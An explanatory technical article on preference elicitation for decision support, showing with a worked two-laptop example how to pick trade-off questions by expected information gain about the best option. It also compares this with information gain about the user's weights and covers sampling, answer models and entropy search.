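# Choosing preference questions by expected information gain about the decision

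## The choice, the weights and the trade-off question

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, usually so that a computer system can recommend one of several options. When a shopper compares laptops or a manager compares job candidates, no option is best at everything, so the right choice depends on how much each quality matters to that person. A decision-support system starts without this information and has to ask for it, but every question takes the user's time and patience, and some questions help far more than others.

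One way to choose the next question is to simulate the possible answers to each candidate question, then ask the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which option is best for the user. *Decisive* (Jain, Mulay and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system built on this rule. The system extracts a table of scores for the options from a set of documents, treats the user's preferences as a hidden list of numbers, and asks about pairs of competing qualities until it can recommend an option. Nearly all work on the subject uses these same few components.

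### The additive model

Take two laptops. Each is an *option*, one of the alternatives the user must choose between, and each has a score on four *dimensions*. The table of scores is the *score matrix*:

| | Price | Speed | Battery | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Higher scores are better on every dimension, so a 9 for price means cheap. Laptop A is cheap and slow, with the better battery. Laptop B is expensive and fast, with the better screen. The example has only two laptops to keep the arithmetic short. A user could just pick one of two, but the method is meant for longer lists. If A scored at least as high as B on every dimension, there would be nothing to ask. Bhattacharjya and Kephart call this absolute dominance in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, and point out that it becomes exponentially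 rarer among randomly generated options as the number of dimensions grows.

The user's *weights* are non-negative numbers, summing to one, that say how much each dimension counts. Under the additive model, the utility of an option is the weighted sum of its scores:

U(option) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

For a user with weights (.5, .2, .2, .1), laptop A is worth .5×9 + .2×3 + .2×6 + .1×4 = 6.7, and laptop B is worth 4.7. Swapping the weights on price and speed reverses the ranking, with A worth 4.9 and B worth 6.5.

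Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the additive model as the simplest and most widely used way of combining scores, and give two conditions for it to hold. The user's preferences over any group of dimensions must not depend on the levels of the remaining dimensions, and the gap between two levels of one dimension must matter equally whatever the levels of the others. Someone who values a bright screen only on a laptop with enough battery to use outdoors violates the second condition. Bhattacharjya and Kephart accept the additive assumption as common practice, but concede that it makes an automated system "more likely to be used (and perhaps misused)".

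A linear model is attractive partly for practical reasons. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) cites support for linear models in psychological research on decision making, and adds that many optimisation programs cannot handle anything else. A catalogue may also hold far more items than a system can reasonably ask about, but Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, stress that one answer about a dimension gives information about every item with a score on it.

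### Why users struggle to state their weights

The obvious course is to ask the user for the weights and do the arithmetic. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, survey the ways of doing so. In direct rating, the user gives each dimension a number from 0 to 100. In point allocation, the user divides 100 points among the dimensions. In the swing method, the user imagines every dimension at its worst, picks the one to raise to its best level first, gives that 100 points and rates the others against it. Riabacke and colleagues conclude that the task is cognitively demanding and that the resulting numbers can depend heavily on the method. Even the small step from direct rating to point allocation makes people less consistent when they repeat the exercise, because they must keep track of the points they have left. (A weight also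 means something only relative to the range of scores on offer, a point that people who rated importance directly missed in the experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995).)

In a more careful method, the analyst asks for exact trade-offs. *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods* (Chen and Pu, 2004) gives an imaginary interview with someone choosing an apartment by the walk to work (0 to 60 minutes) and floor space (10 to 30 square metres). The analyst asks how short the walk from the smallest apartment would have to be to make it as attractive as the largest apartment with a 60-minute walk. The user says about 20 minutes, "but I feel awfully woozy about that". From this answer the analyst derives weights of .61 for distance and .39 for size. Given the user's earlier answers, a reply of 15 minutes would have put the weight on distance at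 .57, and a reply of 40 minutes at .67, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. The full procedure takes at least 5n − 1 questions for n dimensions, or 19 for the laptops.

The errors are also systematic. In the procedure that Sun and colleagues tested on 336 people, a user compares two imaginary options. For example, one has the best possible battery and the worst of everything else. The other starts with the worst of everything, and the user improves its price until the two seem equally good. People tend to stop adjusting too soon. If the true point of balance is halfway from the worst price to the best, but the user stops at four tenths, the battery gets a weight of .4 times that of price instead of .5, and price looks more important than it is. Sun and colleagues found that this anchoring had a significant effect on the weights. Combining questions that use the most important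 dimension as the yardstick with questions that use the least important one reduced the problem but required more questions.

### Asking about two things at a time

A *trade-off question* asks the user to choose between two dimensions, or between two options that trade them off. Examples are "Which matters more to you here, price or speed?" and "Would you rather have this cheap, slow laptop or that fast, expensive one?" The user can answer either one without giving a number. *GUIDE* (2026), which describes a system that learns preferences over investment portfolios, includes both forms among its question types. Guo and Sanner chose comparisons between pairs because harder questions produce noisier answers, and a system learns less from a noisier answer.

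Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, compared choosing with stating a number by asking 80 MBA students to evaluate ski trips on behalf of a company. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued each feature, so the experimenters could measure how far the students strayed from the correct weights. Each student made 18 choices among three trips and, in 18 other tasks, named the level of one feature (the price, for some of the students) that would make two trips equally good. On a scale of 0 to 100, the students rated choosing at 58 for ease and naming a level at 39. They rated their confidence in their answers at 63 when choosing and 43 when naming a level. When they named levels, they overweighted the feature they were adjusting by 46%.

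These were choices among three trips, so the comparison does not quite fit pairwise questions. But each matching task began with a choice between two trips, which took the students 12 seconds on average, compared with 19 for a choice among three. Choosing also had its own distortion, exaggerating the gap between the worst and middle levels of a feature by 39%, compared with only 6% for naming a level. The case for choice questions therefore rests on their being easier and inspiring more confidence.

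The other drawback of pairwise comparisons is their number. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, call them a natural interface because each involves only two alternatives, but 15 options make 15×14/2 = 105 pairs, too many to ask about when someone is buying a laptop. They therefore look only for the best option, which makes comparisons among clearly inferior ones nearly worthless.

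Bhattacharjya and Kephart make the same point with a manager, Zoe, who must hire one of four people. Diane drops out because Chris is at least as good on every count. Zoe then judges that Alice's strengths clearly outweigh the one count on which Bob is better. To choose between Alice and Chris, Zoe decides she would give up one of Alice's six years of experience for one more point of technical skill. With that adjustment, Alice is at least as good as Chris on every count. Zoe hires Alice without stating a weight. The exact value she puts on good references remains unknown, but the decision does not depend on it.

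### Beliefs about the user

To choose questions well, a system needs a way of representing what it does not yet know about the user. The usual device is a probability distribution over the weights. Before any answers this is the *prior*. Bhattacharjya and Kephart suggest, for a system with nothing to go on, a prior that treats all possible sets of weights as equally likely. For the laptops, let there be just four possible sets, with a prior that leans towards users who care about price:

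| | Weights (price, speed, battery, screen) | Prior | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | (.5, .2, .2, .1) | .375 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| W2 | (.5, .2, .1, .2) | .375 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| W3 | (.2, .5, .2, .1) | .125 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| W4 | (.2, .5, .1, .2) | .125 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

The *answer model* is the assumed probability of each answer, given the user's true weights. For example, we might assume that a user who is asked whether price or speed matters more names the one with the larger weight nine times out of ten. Some methods, such as the one in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), assume that users make no mistakes. Each answer then eliminates every set of weights that disagrees with it. This is fast, but one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the user's true weights.

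For questions about two options, a common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which answers become less reliable as the options get closer in utility. In the version that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use, the probability that the user prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)))

A user with weights W1, for whom A leads by 2.0, picks A with probability .88. With weights W2, A leads by 1.6 and the probability is .83. If the laptops were tied, the probability would be .5. Guo and Sanner simulate users with a variant that multiplies the utility gap by a constant, so that some users answer more consistently than others.

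The *posterior* is the probability distribution over the weights after the answers so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability that a user with those weights would have given the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the user says that price matters more than speed, and the answer model assumes nine correct answers in ten, W1 and W2 each get .375×.9 = .3375, while W3 and W4 each get .125×.1 = .0125. These four values add up to .7, so the posterior is .482 each for W1 and W2 and .018 each for W3 and W4. The answer has made W3 and W4 unlikely without ruling them out. If the same user, asked again, said "speed", the two answers would cancel and the probabilities would return exactly to the prior. Wang and colleagues give as a main reason for working with probabilities that a mistaken answer cannot remove the user's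 true preferences from consideration.

### From the weights to the choice

The user came to choose a laptop, not to learn their weights. The *decision distribution* gives, for each option, the posterior probability that it is the best one for this user. Before the first question, the posterior is the same as the prior. Laptop A is best under W1 and W2 and laptop B under W3 and W4, so adding the probabilities gives .75 for A and .25 for B. When the weights can take any value, a system can draw many sets of weights from the posterior and count how often each option is best.

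*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, each with probability p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certainty has none. Applied to the decision distribution, this gives the *decision entropy*, which for the laptops is

.75 × .415 + .25 × 2 = .811 bits

The entropy of the weights is

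2 × (.375 × 1.415) + 2 × (.125 × 3) = 1.811 bits

The difference is exactly one bit because, whichever laptop is best, the user is equally likely to put more weight on the battery or on the screen. Finding out which would remove one bit of uncertainty about the weights but leave the odds on the laptops at three to one.

Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, called decision entropy "the entropy of first rank acceptabilities". An option's first rank acceptability is the share of value functions that rank it first, among those compatible with the user's answers.

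### Ask, update, choose, stop

The interview is a loop. The system picks a question and the user answers it. The system then multiplies its beliefs about the weights by the likelihood of that answer, recomputes the decision distribution, and either picks another question or makes its recommendation.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's procedure follows the loop but uses a simpler rule for picking questions. Their system makes a first ranking from a small set of comparisons that links all the options, directly or through others. It then asks the user to compare the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. The user also says how strong the preference is, as a ratio. The system updates the ranking after every answer, so the leader can change along the way. It can stop when the probability that its recommendation falls short of the best option by more than a set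 tolerance is low enough, or when it reaches the question limit.

If the laptop interview stopped before its first question, the system would recommend A and would be wrong with probability .25. The four dimensions form six pairs it could ask about. Price against speed looks like a promising first question and battery against screen looks like a poor one, but no one could tell by looking with fifty laptops and ten dimensions, so the system has to score each question before asking it.

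## How a candidate question is scored

The system uses its posterior and answer model to calculate the probability of each possible answer to a question and the posterior that would follow. From these it can calculate the question's *decision information gain*, the expected fall in decision entropy from asking it. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2021) defines this quantity for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can, at a cost, find out how earlier patients fared. Ciomek and colleagues use much the same method to choose comparisons between options, and Jain and colleagues use it to choose trade-off questions.

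### The algorithm

The calculation works on samples:

1. Draw a large number of sets of weights from the posterior.
2. Find the best option for each set.
3. Count how often each option is best. The shares form the decision distribution, and their entropy is the current decision entropy.
4. Take a candidate question and one possible answer to it. Use the answer model to find how probable that answer is under each set of weights. The average over all the sets is the probability of the answer.
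5. Count each set in proportion to the probability it gives the answer, as if the user had just given that answer.
6. Recompute the decision distribution and its entropy from the adjusted counts.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other answers, then average the entropies, with each answer counting in proportion to its probability.
8. Subtract this average from the current decision entropy. Score every candidate question like this and ask the one with the largest result.

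In symbols, with D for the best option and A for the answer (not laptop A), the gain is

I(D;A) = H(D) − E[H(D|A)]

H(D) is the current decision entropy, and E[H(D|A)] is the average remaining entropy from step 7. Since H(D) is the same for every question, Filstroff and colleagues leave it out and look for the question with the smallest E[H(D|A)].

Step 5 makes the method practical for interviews. In the medical problem, refitting the statistical model for every simulated outcome takes nearly all the computing time. A trade-off question has only two or three possible answers, and the system can reweight the samples it already has instead of refitting the model.

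### Scoring two questions about the laptops

Eight samples can represent the prior for the laptops exactly, with three copies of W1, three of W2, and one each of W3 and W4. Laptop A is best for six of the samples and laptop B for two, so the decision entropy is 0.811 bits.

For example, the question might be "Price or speed?", with answers that are right 90% of the time. If the user says "price", the six samples that favour A count .9 each, for a total of 5.4, and the two that favour B count .1 each, for a total of .2. The totals add up to 5.6 out of 8, so the probability of this answer is .70, and A's share is 5.4/5.6 = .964. If the user says "speed", the totals are .6 for A and 1.8 for B.

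| Answer | Probability | A is best | B is best | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Price" | .70 | .964 | .036 | .222 bits |
| "Speed" | .30 | .25 | .75 | .811 bits |

The expected remaining entropy is .70 × .222 + .30 × .811 = .399 bits, so the gain is .811 − .399 = .412 bits.

The question "Battery or screen?" has a gain of 0. Of the six samples that favour A, three put more weight on the battery and three on the screen. Whichever the user names, those six count 3 × .9 + 3 × .1 = 3 in total, and the two that favour B count 1. The odds therefore stay at three to one and the entropy at .811 bits.

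The other four questions pair price or speed with battery or screen. Their expected gain is between .033 and .038 bits, assuming a user who weights two dimensions equally names each with probability .5. "Price or battery?" has some value because a user with weights W3, who wants laptop B, cares equally about both and is a little more likely than the others to say "battery". The system should therefore ask about price and speed first, as common sense suggested.

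The answer "speed" turns three-to-one odds on A into three-to-one odds on B, so the recommendation changes but the uncertainty stays the same. All .412 bits of the gain come from the answer "price", which only supports A, already the likelier choice. It may seem wrong that the answer that changes the recommendation adds nothing to the gain.

The oddity disappears if each answer is scored by *relative entropy*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a change in the decision distribution, it is the sum of new × log₂(new/old) over the options. By this measure "speed" moves the distribution by .792 bits and "price" by only .249, and the average is .70 × .249 + .30 × .792 = .412 bits, the same as before. The two averages are always equal, so both methods select the same question even though they score the individual answers differently.

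A single answer can increase the entropy. If the user first says "price" and then, asked again, says "speed", the entropy rises from .222 bits back to .811. But the average reduction in entropy over all the answers to a question is never negative.

### The formula turned round

The gain has a second form, which is often easier to compute:

I(D;A) = H(A) − E[H(A|D)]

Here H(A) is the entropy of the answer, and E[H(A|D)] is the average entropy the answer would still have if the system knew which option was best. The two forms are equal because the total uncertainty about the option and the answer is the same whether one starts with the option and adds what remains uncertain about the answer, or starts with the answer and adds what remains uncertain about the option. So H(D) + E[H(A|D)] = H(A) + E[H(D|A)], and subtracting both conditional terms from each side gives the result.

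For "Price or speed?", the answers have probabilities .70 and .30, so their entropy is .881 bits. Knowing the best laptop would make it possible to predict the answer with 90% accuracy, which leaves .469 bits. The difference is again .412 bits. The answer to "Battery or screen?" is less predictable, with 1 bit of entropy, but knowing the best laptop would not help predict it, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A question is useful when its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given the right choice.

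For the second term, the system has to average the answer probabilities over all the samples that share a best option before it takes the entropy. If it takes the entropy for each sample separately, it computes weight information gain, which is a different criterion. Filstroff and colleagues also give that version, and note that people use it most often because it needs no refitting.

### Which questions to consider

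Ten dimensions make 45 pairs and fifty laptops make 1,225, so a system that can ask about either kind of pair has 1,270 candidate questions. With 1,000 options, there are 499,500 pairs of options alone. It helps to discard most of them before scoring.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) limits its questions to options that are best under at least one plausible set of weights. Its non-Bayesian method counts how many of the user's answers conflict with each sampled set of weights and keeps the sets with the fewest conflicts. The faster of its two rules then asks about the two options that are best for the most sets, while the slower one asks about the pair that divides the sets most evenly. With 1,000 options and six dimensions, the fast rule took 0.04 seconds per step and needed 36 questions on average, while the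 slow one took 4.8 seconds and needed 28. A user would probably accept the wait to save eight questions, but with three dimensions the slow rule saved none.

A more drastic cut is to ask only about the current leader and its rivals. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek offer some support for this with a proof for a model in which the user states each preference as a ratio. In that model, comparing two options directly makes the estimated gap between them more precise than any other single new question would. The proof doesn't establish which gap is worth estimating more precisely, and they describe their own focus on the leader as a deliberately simple heuristic.

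Repeated questions need a separate rule. Once the user has said "price", the highest-scoring of the six laptop questions is "Price or speed?" again, with a gain of 0.085 bits. The answer model assumes an independent 10% chance of error each time, so asking again checks the first answer. A real user is more likely to repeat that answer, right or wrong, and to wonder whether the system was listening. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek allow each pair only once.

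The answer model also affects comparisons between different types of question, which matters for a system like *GUIDE* that mixes several. If the system asks "Laptop A or laptop B?" and uses the Bradley-Terry model for the answer, the gain is .313 bits. This is less than for "Price or speed?", even though the laptop question is about the decision itself. The only reason is that the assumed error rate is higher for choices between laptops (12 to 17%, depending on the weights) than for choices between dimensions (a flat 10%). If people actually find it easier to choose between laptops, the ranking is wrong, and more computation won't reveal the error.

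Users may also decline to answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the information gain of a survey question for the probability of getting a response. If skipping a question is unrelated to the user's preferences, the adjusted gain is the original gain multiplied by that probability. For example, if a third of users skip "Price or speed?", its gain falls from .412 to .275 bits, which is still far above the other five questions.

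Some systems show a slate of items and ask for the favourite. A catalogue of 1,000 items has about eight trillion possible slates of five, too many to score one by one. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses gradients to search for a good slate instead of scoring a fixed list.

### Fast enough for an interview

The work grows with the number of samples times the number of questions times the number of answers. Fifty laptops and ten dimensions give 1,270 possible questions with two answers each, so 10,000 samples require about 25 million small calculations per question asked, which a modern computer can do easily. Comparing every pair of 1,000 options with the same number of samples takes 10 billion.

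The system must also find the best option for each sample, but only once. Escamocher and colleagues do this before the interview starts and reuse the result for every user who faces the same options. With 1,000 options, this step took 8 seconds for 2,000 sets of weights and 40 seconds for 10,000. For comparison, they also ran a Bayesian method that chooses questions by their value to the final recommendation. With 50,000 samples, it took 2.6 to 5.5 seconds per question.

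In 2010, Guo and Sanner argued that people will not find a system useful if it takes more than a few seconds to come up with a question, so they avoided sampling. Their system describes each weight by a normal distribution and stores only its mean and standard deviation. An answer cuts away part of the distribution, so the exact posterior is no longer normal, and it breaks into a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of answers. After each answer, Guo and Sanner therefore replace the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. This step, called *moment matching*, comes from TrueSkill, a system for rating players' skill.

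The normal distributions also make the next calculation easy. The utility of an item is a sum of weights, so it also has a normal distribution, and so does the difference between two items. A standard formula then gives the probability that the user prefers one item to the other, or is indifferent. The drawback is that the system treats the weights as independent, which Guo and Sanner call "a strong modeling assumption". When a user says that price matters more than speed, the system can raise its estimate for price and lower the one for speed, but it cannot store the fact that price has the higher weight.

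Even so, considering every pair was too slow. With only 20 items, the system took 10.4 seconds to choose a question. Guo and Sanner cut this to 1.0 second by considering only pairs that included the current leader, which reduced the number of pairs from 190 to 19. The restriction barely affected quality, because after the second question the full search always picked a pair containing the leader anyway. Both times come to about 55 milliseconds per pair on a desktop computer of the period. At that rate, choosing a question for another of their data sets, which has 120 items (personal computers), would take six and a half minutes with every pair and six and a half seconds with the restriction.

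They tested the restricted method on simulated users choosing among the 20 artificial items, the 120 computers and 506 Boston houses. The users' answers followed a different model from the one the system assumed, which makes the test more demanding. Over 20 trials on each problem, the restricted method was among the best methods at every number of questions.

Guo and Sanner scored questions by the expected loss from recommending the wrong item, not by entropy. Their updating method and answer probabilities would work for either, but the last step is harder for entropy because it requires the probability that each option beats all the others at once. With more than a few options, there is no simple formula for that probability, even when every utility has a normal distribution. A system can instead estimate it by drawing samples from the normal distributions and counting how often each option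 comes out best, as in the basic algorithm.

### Too few samples

The eight samples for the laptops matched the prior exactly, but real samples would not. Suppose chance produces four copies of W1, two of W2, and one each of W3 and W4. Among the samples that favour A, users who care more about the battery now outnumber those who care more about the screen, while among the samples that favour B the two groups are equal. The answer to "Battery or screen?" therefore appears to be informative about which laptop is best, and the question scores 0.010 bits when it should score 0.

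This error tends to make the estimated gains too high, because chance differences between groups of samples look like information. The effect is especially strong when many options share few samples. In the extreme case, every sample has a different best option, so knowing the best option identifies the sample, and the calculation gives the information gain about the weights. Choosing the question with the highest score makes the overestimate worse, because it favours questions whose scores happen to be too high. Using the same samples for all the questions helps, since some of the errors then cancel.

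Small samples also miss options. If a laptop has one chance in a thousand of being the best, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples will rank it first. Escamocher and colleagues point out that their method can never recommend an option that no sample ranks first. In 100 simulated interviews with 1,000 options and five dimensions, it found the right option 97 times with 2,000 samples and 100 times with 10,000. The extra samples raised the time per question from 0.02 to 0.10 seconds, so there was little reason to use fewer.

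If all sets of weights are equally likely, they can be sampled evenly by drawing a number for each dimension from an exponential distribution and dividing each number by the total. Escamocher and colleagues warn that drawing the numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 instead produces too many sets with nearly equal weights and too few in which one dimension dominates.

Samples also become less useful as answers accumulate, because each answer makes some of them count for less, and eventually a handful determine almost the whole result. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the samples' importance weights divided by the sum of the squares of those weights. If a question divides the samples evenly and its answer is right 90% of the time, one answer reduces the effective sample size to 61% of its previous value. After ten unrelated questions of this kind,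 10,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 70. Drawing fresh samples from the current posterior every few questions fixes this. Copying the samples that still count restores their number but adds no new sets of preference weights.

### Ties

When two options are equally good for a sample, the system should pick one at random or give each half of the sample's weight. If it always picks the first on the list, the order of the list affects the decision distribution.

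Duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose the shop lists laptop A twice. The decision distribution becomes .375, .375 and .25, with an entropy of 1.561 bits. No question can separate the two copies, so if A is the right choice, the entropy never falls below 1 bit. The questions' scores do not change, and "Price or speed?" still gains .412 bits. But a system that waits for the entropy to fall below some threshold would keep asking forever, so it should merge identical options first.

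Ties between questions are harmless by comparison. For example, "Price or battery?" and "Price or screen?" have the same score. Escamocher and colleagues take the first of the tied questions they find.

### Entropy search

Engineers had been using the same idea to choose experiments. *Bayesian optimisation* is a way of finding the highest or lowest point of an unknown function when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. In *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions*, Villemonteix, Vazquez and Walter give the example of car design, where simulating a single crash can take 24 hours. Choosing where to measure next is like choosing what to ask next, and the possible designs correspond to the options in the decision.

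Villemonteix and colleagues argued that the place where the lowest point probably lies may not be the best place to measure. They simulated many functions that agreed with the measurements so far, noted where each one was lowest, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. Since a measurement can return any number, they represented the possible results with ten equally likely values and averaged the entropy over them. Choosing among 1,000 candidate measurements took about five minutes on a personal computer, which is too slow for an interview but short compared with a day-long simulation. The general strategy of reducing uncertainty step by step came from Geman and Jedynak's 1995 work.

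One of their tests compared the entropy method with *expected improvement*, a rule that picks the measurement with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far. The test function had three equally low points, at a height of about .4. After 15 measurements, expected improvement had found one of them almost exactly but was far from the other two, while the entropy method had rough estimates of all three, the best of which was at a height of .85. After 35 measurements, the entropy method had found all three, and expected improvement still had only one. Someone who needed a single good answer quickly would have done better with expected improvement, since telling equally good answers apart has no practical value.

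Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, named the approach and worked out how to handle a continuous range of options. Suppose an investor can put any share of their savings into stocks, from 0 to 100%. No two samples will have exactly the same best share, so every sample counts as a separate option and the decision distribution doesn't show which shares are more likely to be best. Grouping the shares into bands solves this, but the entropy then depends on the width of the bands. If all shares are equally likely to be best, bands of 10% give an entropy of 3.3 bits and bands of 1% give 6.6. The gain is much less sensitive to the width. For example, an answer that rules out the lower half of the range removes one bit in both cases.

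Hennig and Schuler use a limited number of points, placed more densely where the optimum is likely to be. They measure entropy relative to a uniform distribution so that the spacing does not distort the result. They could compute the probability that each point is the best either by sampling or by an approximation whose computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of points. For small problems they preferred the approximation because it shows how the probabilities respond to small changes, which helps in finding the best measurement. With 50 points, the program took about ten seconds to choose a measurement.

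They also considered scoring a measurement by how far it would move the current distribution, but rejected this, arguing that it rewards change in any direction. As the laptop example showed, the two scores are equal if the averages are exact, so their objection can matter only when the averages are approximated.

Hernández-Lobato, Hoffman and Ghahramani (2014), in *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions*, rearranged the formula, a step that *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) credits with making the method tractable. In the original form, the program has to work out a new distribution for the location of the optimum for every candidate measurement and every possible result. The rearranged form needs only the entropy of the result, which has a simple formula when the result has a normal distribution.

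The second term still takes some effort to compute, because it requires predicting the result as if the location of the optimum were known. Strictly, the function must then be lower at every other point than at the optimum, a condition nobody can handle exactly. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues replace it with simpler conditions, such as requiring the function to be lower at the point under consideration. They report better accuracy and efficiency than entropy search.

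Preference questions about a fixed list of options do not need these approximations. A system can sample a best option by drawing a set of weights and finding which option ranks first under them. To predict an answer given that laptop A is best, it averages the answer probabilities over the sampled weights for which A is best.

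## Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about the choice

A system can also score questions by how much they would teach it about the user, whatever the options are. *Weight information gain* is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior over the weights from asking a question. The idea comes from experimental design. Filstroff and colleagues trace it to Dennis Lindley, who suggested in 1956 that experimenters should look for the largest expected gain in information about the unknown parameters of a model. With W for the weights and A for the answer, the gain is

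I(W;A) = H(A) − E[H(A|W)]

This is the second form of the earlier formula, with the weights in place of the best option, so the last term reflects only the user's mistakes.

For the laptops, with answers that are right 90% of the time, the mistakes account for .469 bits. The two answers to "Battery or screen?" are equally likely at the start of the interview, so the question gains 1 − .469 = .531 bits about the weights, while "Price or speed?" gains only .412. A system that chooses questions to learn the weights will therefore begin with the battery and the screen, the only pair that gives no information about which laptop to recommend. After the answer, it still recommends laptop A and is still wrong with probability .25. Asking about price and speed would have reduced that probability to .10.

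Scoring by weight information gain picks the worse question because the prior leans towards users who care about price, which makes the answer to the better question, "Price or speed?", partly predictable. With an even prior, each question would gain .531 bits. This scoring favours questions about the most uncertain weights, but the user's choice may depend on a weight that is already partly known.

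In this small example the mistake wastes one question, since the system asks about price and speed next. If the laptops had three more pairs of dimensions like battery and screen, that divide users evenly but don't affect which laptop is best, the system would ask four useless questions before the useful one.

### Splitting the gain

The two kinds of gain have an exact relationship. Let D be the best option, as before, and consider what the answer reveals about the weights and the best option together. The chain rule for information allows us to count this in either order:

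I(W,D;A) = I(D;A) + I(W;A|D)

I(W,D;A) = I(W;A) + I(D;A|W)

The weights determine the best option, so someone who knows W also knows D and cannot learn anything more about it from the answer. I(D;A|W) is therefore zero, which leaves

I(W;A) = I(D;A) + I(W;A|D)

Weight information gain equals decision information gain plus a surplus, I(W;A|D), which is how much someone who already knew the best option would still learn about the weights from the answer. The surplus cannot affect the choice by itself, but it may become useful when combined with a later answer.

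| Question | Gain about the weights | Gain about the decision | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or speed? | .412 | .412 | 0 |
| Battery or screen? | .531 | 0 | .531 |
| Speed or battery? Speed or screen? | .143 | .033 | .110 |
| Price or battery? Price or screen? | .074 | .038 | .037 |

Figures are in bits and rounded. The top rows show the two extreme cases, but in the lower rows, too, the questions rank differently by information about the weights than by information about the decision. "Speed or battery?" gives almost twice as much information about the weights as "Price or battery?" but slightly less about the decision.

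It would be wrong to conclude that the battery doesn't matter to the user. Laptop A's lead over laptop B is

6 × (price weight − speed weight) + 2 × (battery weight − screen weight)

so a user who cares more about the battery does like A more. With weights W1 the lead is 2.0, and with W2, where the screen counts for more, it is 1.6. Either way A wins. For a user who cared equally about price and speed, the battery and the screen would settle the matter, and the question about them would be the right one to ask. Whether an answer is surplus depends on the options and on what the system already believes.

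One consequence of the formula is that a question can never teach more about the decision than about the weights. Another concerns how much there is to learn. With fifty laptops, the decision entropy is at most log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, and once the system has removed them the interview has done its job. Weights that can take any value have no such limit, because it is always possible to learn them to another decimal place. (For such weights the entropy is an integral instead of a sum. Its value depends on the units and can be negative, but the gain from a question does not have these problems.)

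### The same uncertainty about weights, very different choices

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example of how much the two kinds of uncertainty can differ in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*. Their example is a tracked vehicle with six adjustable measurements and four objectives: a small rear overhang, a short vehicle, a large area of track touching the ground and a small turning circle. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights, centred on equal weights, and computed the best design for each.

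Only five designs came out best, with probabilities of .505, .186, .161, .121 and .027, which gives a decision entropy of 1.88 bits. So few designs came out best because all the objectives and constraints are linear in this version of the problem, so there is always a best design at a corner of the feasible set. Large changes in the weights often lead to the same corner.

Liu and colleagues summarise the result with the *Fréchet variance*, which here is the average squared distance of the best design from the average best design, after rescaling the measurements. They then changed the distribution of the weights:

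| Average weights | Variance of each weight | Spread of the best designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2719 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1302 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.3177 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1 (track contact emphasised) | 0.5 | 0.1782 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 (turning circle emphasised) | 0.5 | 0.0092 |

Cutting the variance of the weights by a factor of five only halved the spread of the designs. Emphasising the turning circle, with the variance setting unchanged, reduced the spread by a factor of 30.

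The second comparison is not quite fair, because only the ratios between the weights affect which design is best, and when one average weight triples, the same variance becomes smaller relative to the total. But this is equally true whether the emphasis is on the turning circle or on track contact. These two settings have exactly the same entropy over the weights, since one is the other with two objectives swapped, yet the spread of the best designs is 19 times larger when the emphasis is on track contact. Someone who cares a lot about the turning circle gets nearly the same vehicle whatever their other preferences are, while the best vehicle for someone who cares a lot about track contact still depends on those preferences. A system that used only the entropy of the weights could not distinguish these two users.

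Liu and colleagues suggest that a wide spread means the designer should find out more about the user's preferences, but they don't study how to choose the questions. Unlike decision entropy, their measure usefully takes into account how far apart the designs are. Three of the five designs differ only in the position of the axle mount, which is at 4.5, 6 or 15 inches. Decision entropy treats moving the mount from 4.5 to 6 inches the same as switching to a vehicle nearly four times as long.

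### When the two criteria agree

The two criteria give every question the same score if the surplus is always zero. This happens when each set of weights has a different best option, because learning the best option then reveals the weights. Liu and colleagues include a small example with one variable x and two curved objectives, 1 − x − x² and 2 − 3x − x². If the weights sum to one and the second is w, the best x is −(1 + 2w)/2. Every change in w moves the best x, so learning anything about w also means learning something about the decision. With linear objectives, the best x would jump from one end of its range to the other, and most of what the system learned about w would be surplus.

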